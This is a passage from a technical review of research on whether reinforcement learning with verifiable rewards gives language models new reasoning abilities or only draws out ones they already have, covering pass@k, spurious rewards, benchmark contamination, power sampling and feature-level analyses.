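Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they tested. Oat-Zero, which others had trained from the same base model with RL, lost its lead at large k. They concluded that distillation adds reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RLVR uses only patterns the base model already has.

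Unlike RL, distillation gives the student a teacher's solutions, which contain knowledge that the student may lack. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the teacher's way of reasoning. They distilled a model using only the teacher's answers to questions that the base model could already solve. It became more accurate without gaining coverage, and it got worse on the hardest questions, much as RL-trained models do. DeepSeek's distilled model, by contrast, gained both accuracy and coverage.

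Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends coverage only when it adds new knowledge. DeepSeek's model was reportedly trained on about 800,000 responses, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference. Still, the experiment shows that imitating a stronger model does not always extend a student's coverage.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues raises doubts about the perplexity result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on up to eight of its own correct responses per training question, and its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct responses from the RL-trained version instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. The RL-trained model's correct responses were evidently better training data than the base model's. Kim and colleagues conclude that such responses were absent from the base model's distribution before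 RL. The experiment can't establish that they were absent, because the result would have been the same if the base model had produced them only rarely.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right one. Guessing this way would solve about 19 of the 30 problems, the same number that the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved. Models don't guess evenly across that range, so the model's 19 correct answers weren't necessarily guesses. But a score of that size at k = 1,024 is poor evidence of reasoning unless somebody reads the solutions.

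Other tests are even easier to pass by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* used a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them, and the base model answered every problem correctly at least once in 8,192 attempts.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a problem from the 2026 AIME that the open model Mathstral-7B answered correctly 6 times in 4,096 attempts, while a version trained with RL never did. Under pass@k, this counts as a problem that only the base model can solve. But all six answers rested on wrong reasoning, and blind guessing would have produced about four correct answers in as many attempts. Trained models also benefit from luck. On a problem from the 2025 exam, only the trained model found the answer, and its example solution also had faulty logic.

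Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions by hand. They looked at the GSM8K questions that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such questions and gave at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much the same as before.

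The hand checks are convincing for grade-school problems, where a correct solution is short and easy to recognize. They are weaker evidence for the AIME because they cover only six hard problems, of which the base model had valid reasoning for five and the trained model for four. The solution to the problem about 900 residents also shows that faulty reasoning could be judged valid.

Their coding results are a better reply, because luck matters little in coding and the starting models still overtook the trained ones. Crossovers also occur with too few attempts for blind guessing to matter much. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model solved 11 of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME within 32 attempts, and three RL-trained versions solved 11, 9 and 8. Blind guessing would solve about one. But the differences are only two or three problems on a single exam, and the study found that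 the results depended on the exam.

Requiring a minimum success rate reduces the influence of luck. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five sets of problems that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of its attempts, and 1.1% in at least 80%. After GRPO, these figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Cover@τ is a good measure of reliability, but it doesn't distinguish sharpening from expansion. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 30%, the problem is newly counted as solved under Cover@0.2, even though the base model already solved it in 10% of its attempts.

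### Counting only correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the crossover is a fault of the metric. They propose CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

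One of their examples is an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B's solution treats the rhombus as a square and places the intersection of the diagonals on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still reaches the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this as a success, while CoT-Pass@K rejects it because the reasoning is wrong.

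There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters judge each one three times. They then compared the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. The lead was clearest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

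The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH500 and another mathematics contest, the base model reasoned correctly within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even by the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers had not prepared it for Minerva's physics problems with free-form answers.

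They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that a response with correct reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and q the share of responses with correct reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average score of

(1 − q)(α − β)/σ,

and flawed reasoning an average score of −q(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, the first score is positive and the second negative. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the scores are about +1.46 and −0.36.

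This argument shows why correct reasoning should become more common, but sharpening would have the same effect. The argument also fails on any question where a faulty shortcut gives the right answer more often than proper reasoning does. Once nearly every answer to a question is correct, the reward is nearly the same for good and bad reasoning. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

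The AIME result depends on whether the judge detects bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some difficult problems and found it fairly reliable. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge by inserting errors into 720 correct solutions. It approved 90% of the unedited solutions and 92% of those with one number changed in the middle of the reasoning. When they changed only the final answer to a wrong one, the judge still approved 71%. Two larger judges were better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also missed the errors in the reasoning.

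The judge may do better on the mistakes that base models make, since treating every rhombus as a square is a more obvious error than a single altered number in a long solution. The results of Taşaltı and colleagues suggest that judges do react to something in older models' solutions. One of the larger judges approved 62% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. The average difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was correspondingly smaller for the newer models, at 4.1 points compared with 19.7 for the Qwen2.5 models. But since the judges miss errors planted in the reasoning, their approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

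Even with a perfect judge, the prompt could produce a misleading gap. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length. A setting in the prompt can switch this "thinking" off. They trained the model with GRPO for 100 steps with thinking off, then tested it with thinking on and off on 250 of the harder MATH problems. They also had a judge model check the reasoning on 50 especially hard ones.

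| Model | Thinking | pass@1 | pass@256 | CoT-Pass@192 on 50 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | off | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
| After RL | off | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Before RL | on | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| After RL | on | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |

With thinking off, RL raised CoT-Pass@192 by 36 points, a large gain like those Wen and colleagues report. Turning thinking on, with a longer token limit, raised it by 34 points without RL. With thinking on in both cases, RL improved pass@1 by 7 points and left pass@256 almost unchanged. The remaining 10-point gain on the hard problems is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 20.

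Lin and colleagues present this as a way to reconcile the two earlier studies. In their model, most of the apparent gain in reasoning came from a habit that the prompt had suppressed. But their evidence is one run of one very small model, and Qwen2.5-32B had no thinking mode to switch on. Their result shows that the prompt can produce a gap in CoT-Pass@K, but not that it produced the gap on the AIME.

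### What zero correct answers prove

Claims about lost or newly gained problems often rest on a model that never found the answer. Setting (1 − p)^n, the probability that n attempts all fail, to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate p,

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. Kim and colleagues use it to define which questions lie outside a model's distribution. With no success in 256 samples, their bound is 1.2%. The same formula gives the other rows.

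| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be up to | About one success in |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 22 attempts |
| 256 | 1.2% | 86 attempts |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 340 attempts |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 2,700 attempts |

A model that fails all 8,192 attempts at a question may still have a success rate of nearly 0.04%. RL can learn from successes that rare if it samples the question often enough. At a rate of 0.03%, a run with 16 rollouts on the question in each of 1,000 steps would produce about five successes even if the model never improved. If the trained model then solved the question half the time, it would have gained a practical ability, but training would have started from successes the base model could already produce.

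Similarly, some problems that a model seems unable to solve after RL may be ones it now solves less often. A trained model that solves an AIME problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 13% chance of failing to solve it in 1,024 samples.

The bound also holds only for the prompt, sampling settings and token limit of the test. Lin and colleagues chose their 50 hard problems because the untrained model, with thinking off, failed each one in all of its first 64 attempts. In 192 further attempts with the same prompt, it found the right answer to 24 of the problems, though the judge accepted its reasoning for only 8. With thinking on and a higher token limit, the same model found the right answer to 30, and the judge accepted its reasoning for 25.

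## Gains obtained with almost no teaching

If a model's accuracy jumps after training that carried no information about which answers are right, the ability was probably there before. Several groups have produced similar jumps by changing only how a base model's answers are sampled, or by training on random rewards or a single problem. These experiments are the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning elicits abilities a model already has, but many of them use the same family of models and a benchmark those models had probably seen.

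### Sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if RL only sharpens a model, it should be possible to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. They chose the power distribution. If the base model gives a whole response y the probability π0(y), the power distribution gives it

π0(y)^α / Z,

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 4, the value they used, a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

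Power sampling's target distribution, proportional to π0(y)^α, is the optimal policy for RL with a KL penalty when the reward is log π0(y) and the penalty weight is 1/(α − 1), here one third. This follows because π0(y)^α equals π0(y) exp((α − 1) log π0(y)). Power sampling therefore aims for the result of an RL run that uses no checker and rewards the model for responses to which it already assigns high probability.

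Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has one continuation, or B, which has three. The complete response that begins with A has a probability of 40%, and each of the three that begin with B has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the chances of starting with A and B are proportional to 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, so the model starts with B 84% of the time. Under the power distribution, they are proportional to 0.4^4 and 3 × 0.2^4, so it starts with A 84% of the time. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution helps with reasoning because a step can be likely overall even though every way of continuing it is poor.

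Nobody can compute Z, which sums over all possible responses. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. It builds a response in blocks:

1. The base model writes the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program computes how much more probable the new version is than the old one under the power distribution, and corrects for how readily the model proposes each version. If the resulting ratio is above 1, it keeps the new version. Otherwise it keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio.
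4. After ten such rewrites, the program moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on the MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and the GRPO training did not include programming. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one answer per problem.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
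| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling gave the two Qwen models about 86% of the gain they got from GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone gave them 67% and 54%, so changing one setting was enough to get over half of GRPO's gain. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, almost 60 points on HumanEval, comes from a GRPO run that made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming, so it is weak evidence about RL in general.

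Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was above GRPO's for every k larger than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. But the method favors probable answers whether they are right or wrong. If a wrong response is twice as likely as the right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it sixteen times as likely, whereas a reward for correctness would correct the error.

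Power sampling also takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. For a response of average length, 679 tokens, it generates 8.84 times as many tokens. Karan and Du compare this with the computation needed for one pass of GRPO training, but a developer trains a model once and must run power sampling on every question. The multiplier also grows with length, and at the same settings a 10,000-token answer would require about 130 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later samplers need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, save work by rewriting mainly near the few tokens where the model is uncertain.

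On harder problems the gain may disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same method, also with α = 4, to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 11.1% when the model always took its most probable next token. On the 30 problems from 2025, the scores were 13.8%, 9.6% and 13.3%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% across the AIME problems. So the method helps mainly where the model's most probable reasoning is usually right, as on MATH500. Similar scores also don't show that RL itself acts like a power transformation, which researchers have tested separately with chess.

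### Two opening tokens

An even smaller intervention can have a similar effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version of the model. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised MATH500 accuracy from 72% to 87%.

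They found these openings without looking at any correct answers. For each model, they took 20 openings it was already likely to produce, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose continuations agreed most on the final answer.

RL makes the same openings more common. After 300 steps of GRPO, the probability of the chosen opening had risen from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. When the untrained Olmo continued an opening written by the RL-trained model, it was about as accurate as that model. When the researchers supplied the opening throughout training, further RL added little. The opening also lengthened Olmo's answers from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but length doesn't explain the effect. When all answers were cut off at the same number of tokens, those with the opening were more accurate at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or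 more, and some openings made answers far longer but less accurate than the model's normal ones.

The word itself is arbitrary. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data from Olmo's middle training stage. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and trained the model again from the same checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening, this model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They then edited the data further so that "Okay" introduced questions instead of solutions. When its response began with "Okay", the model trained on this data wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

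This is strong evidence that RL improved the MATH500 score mostly by getting the model to start its answers in the right way. But Olmo's developers had already trained the base model on worked reasoning, so much of the teaching happened before RL.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested RL with the information removed from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each of five reward rules. The first was the ordinary rule, which rewarded correct answers. The second rewarded the answer the model gave most often before training. The third rewarded any response with a final answer in the required box, right or wrong. The fourth applied only to questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. The fifth gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss.

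| Reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Boxed answer | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%, so random rewards raised it to about 71%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with rewards for wrong answers, but the Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards, and the OLMo2 models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so Qwen2.5-Math's improvement must have come from something it already had and the others lacked.

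Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to more frequent use of code. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it were right 28.0% of the time. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for solutions without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) Under random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. They say repeating less is another habit that can improve scores.

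Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, which supports the explanation. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which used code in 92% of its answers but did better without it. Under the rewards that changed that model's approach, 94% of its gain came from questions on which it stopped writing code. RL mostly moved both Qwen models towards the better of two approaches they already had.

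A reward decided by a coin toss should push every response up as often as down, so it is odd that it can move a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one step may go. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at sampling time, GRPO discards pushes that would move it further away but still applies pushes back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the resulting bias. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, but it can fall by 20% and then get pushed back up, so on average it gains. A token that starts at 50% can cross either limit, so the pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore make a model's most likely habits even more likely, which helps if those habits are good.

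Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, although scores in single runs could rise or fall by chance. Other researchers doubt that clipping is the whole cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. It also reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Prompts do affect the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

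### Had the models seen the test?

Another explanation for Qwen's unusual response to bad rewards is that the models had memorized the benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, Qwen's exact completion rate was zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B.

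Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers concluded that memorization was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH500.

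Their audit convincingly shows that MATH500 is contaminated for these models, but the arithmetic experiment is not enough to support their whole conclusion. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from MATH500 problems in more ways than being new to the model, and a general habit such as planning a solution in code may not help with them. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. But it stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories. It may have memorized ways of solving familiar kinds of question as well as particular answers.

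The AIME results are consistent with memorization playing a large role. On the 2024 exam, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which was written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other four rewards, whose gains ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn in the 2026 revision of their paper that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

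Recalling a memorized answer is also a form of elicitation, since the answer was in the model before RL, just as a skill would be. But recall gives no reason to expect improvement on new problems. It also weakens the evidence from power sampling and from training on a single problem, because the best-known results for both come from Qwen2.5 models on MATH500.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used proper rewards but almost no data. In one of their problems, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer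 key lists 12.8.

The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could almost solve this problem before training. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% ended in 12.8, the slightly wrong answer that earned the reward. Training on this one problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a different single problem raised it to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

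The model trained on a single problem but made about 1.9 million attempts at it, 1,024 in each of 1,860 steps. It got the problem right almost every time before step 100, yet its average over six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860 its reasoning on the training problem had become a mix of the correct calculation and gibberish in several languages. Its answers to test questions were still readable, and its MATH500 accuracy was 74%.

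Most of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly. Only 60% of the base model's MATH500 responses contained a boxed answer, and about 40% ended in repetition. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded the model only for giving an answer the checker could read, correct or not, accuracy reached 65.4%, which is 29 of the 37 points. Accuracy reached 63.4% after 20 steps of training that used no reward and only made the outputs more random. The base model had often failed to reach an answer at all. Correct answers left outside the box don't explain its low score, since a judge model that ignored the box also put its accuracy at about 36%.

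That leaves 7 points for the reward for correctness, and some of those may be possible without training. When the researchers put the sail problem and a solution the model had written into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, while RL on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. The effect was much smaller outside the Qwen family. RL on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8%, though RL on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it by only 2.4 points.

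### Habits from earlier training

These differences between families suggest that how much RL can help a model depends on what the model does before RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking after an error, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They tested models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under the same RL training, a small Qwen model that already showed these habits improved far more than a Llama model of similar size that mostly lacked them. After fine-tuning on examples that contained the habits, Llama improved about as much from RL as Qwen had, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong.

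Since training on wrong solutions worked, Llama can't have needed the examples for their answers. RL amplified the habits once Llama had them, but did little to create them during the training run. The experiment also shows that a model can lack a habit before RL and still be able to learn it, because a short stage of imitation was enough to add it.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is hard to trace a model's behavior to its source. Training small models from scratch on known mixtures of open data avoids this problem. In these experiments, RL made the models converge on one dominant style of output and amplified patterns from the pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different styles even when they were trained on the same mixture, so the data alone doesn't determine which style becomes dominant. RL on easier questions also improved performance on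 harder ones, which suggests that more than the style of output transferred.

### What correct rewards add

Several of these studies found effects that uninformative rewards did not reproduce. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, it first used more code and then gradually less, as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. They took this as a sign that it was learning something real. Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained a model only on finding the cube root of 2,048, the one step of the sail problem it found hard. It reached only 65.4% on MATH500, no better than when it was rewarded for a readable answer, so the full problem gave it useful practice that the last step alone did not.

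On the random arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score above what the untrained model achieved with the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass that mark. Sixteen attempts is a small number, so the result doesn't show that training gave the model new abilities, but memorized answers can't explain it either.

MATH500 could hardly have shown whether RL adds new abilities, because Yue and colleagues' base model already solved nearly all of the benchmark's problems within 256 attempts. A 25-point gain in average accuracy must therefore come mostly from problems the model could already solve some of the time. The experiments with sampling, opening tokens and bad rewards show that much of RL's gain on such familiar benchmarks comes from drawing out abilities the model already had, but they can't show that RL does only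 this, because that depends on problems the starting model fails even after many attempts.

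## What changes in tokens, moves and internal features

Pass@k can't distinguish a model that has learned a new method from one that more often picks the better of two methods it already had. Researchers have therefore examined the probabilities of single tokens, activity inside the network and single moves in chess.

### Most token probabilities barely change

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it. One came from SimpleRL-Zoo. The other, DAPO-32B, was trained with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and leaves unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. In each comparison, the trained model wrote answers to AIME problems. At every position in those answers, the researchers compared the two models' next-token probabilities given the same preceding text.

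They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the base model's distribution, Q the trained model's, and M the average of the two, then

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Meng and colleagues treat a value above 0.1 as high. If two candidate tokens had probabilities of 72% and 28%, swapping those probabilities would give a divergence of about 0.1.

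On the 2024 AIME, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions, so fine-tuning doesn't always change so few. RL's changes were largest on average near the start of a response, which fits the finding that two opening tokens can account for much of its gain.

The few changed positions matter a great deal. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. A second experiment reversed the roles. The table gives the results for the 2024 AIME, counting only replacements that changed the token.

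| Main writer | Source of the replacements | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

So the base model can write more than nine tenths of a successful solution if something else makes the remaining choices. Those choices can still provide a lot of guidance, since picking one of three plausible tokens 280 times can convey about 440 bits of information, and specifying an AIME answer takes only about 10. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the base model was close to finding the solutions alone.

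Meng and colleagues found that, at positions where the base and trained models' predictions diverged strongly, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. This was true more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The researchers conclude that RL mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may be important, because DAPO, the stronger of the two models, makes more of them.

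That caution is justified, because a small percentage of positions can make a large difference to a whole response. If a DAPO response has 280 positions with high divergence, 5% of them is 14, and a base model that gave each of those 14 choices a probability of 1% would make all of them once in 10^28 attempts. This isn't its chance of solving the problem, since some of the choices may only affect wording and the base model may have other routes to the answer. A swap experiment limited to the rare tokens would directly test how much they contribute.

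### Old mechanisms and new timing

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a larger dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a step that checks a result. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes.

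In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used these tools to separate which kinds of reasoning step a model can perform from when it performs them. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the tokens the trained model would write. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the trained model's activations to identify which kind of step should come next, and steers the base model with the matching vector.

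For four RL-trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and trained model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered an average of 11% of the gap, and almost none for the two smallest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

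The contrast is informative because the same method produced both figures, and it agrees with the earlier finding that distillation can raise the whole pass@k curve. The 76% is harder to interpret. The vectors were learned from the trained model's own tokens, and that model also supplied all the timing during the test. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH, and on MATH, changing the sampling method can recover much of RL's gain without training. Timing is also a real ability, since a model that can check a result but rarely does so at the right moment may fail problems that it would solve after learning when to check.

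In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed one model during training instead of comparing its start and end. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RL run. They planted errors in correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's activations. For the added-3 error, the classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the variation was within the margin of error. A classifier trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance at the reasoning steps.

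Bangera and Gupta infer that RL changed the model's output but not its internal representation of errors. However, this run produced little improvement to explain. Average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three of the test's 128 problems. Their first checkpoint also comes 200 steps into the run, so they could not see any earlier change.

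Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one dictionary of features on the starting model and all its RL checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 training steps. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, formula markers and breaks between solution steps, while those that weakened responded to things like the objects and units in a problem.

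Steering the base model with the strengthened features raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, which is good evidence that the short run mostly taught formatting. When Du and colleagues continued RL for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model improved at more than formatting. They found a set of arithmetic features whose removal made the model worse at mathematics, but adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of RL's gain. They suggest that reasoning needs a computation that unfolds over time, which constant steering can't provide.

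Researchers can also train one dictionary on a pair of models and look for features that belong to only one of them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that a base model and its RL-trained version share most of their features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) finds a distinct group of model-specific features for interacting with tools in a 3-billion-parameter model that learned tool use through RL. Yet passing the pre-RL model's activations through the joint dictionary raised its rate of correct tool use by 6.8 points without changing its parameters. Features that look specific to one model may therefore depend on something the other can also use.

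### Thirteen features that appear during training

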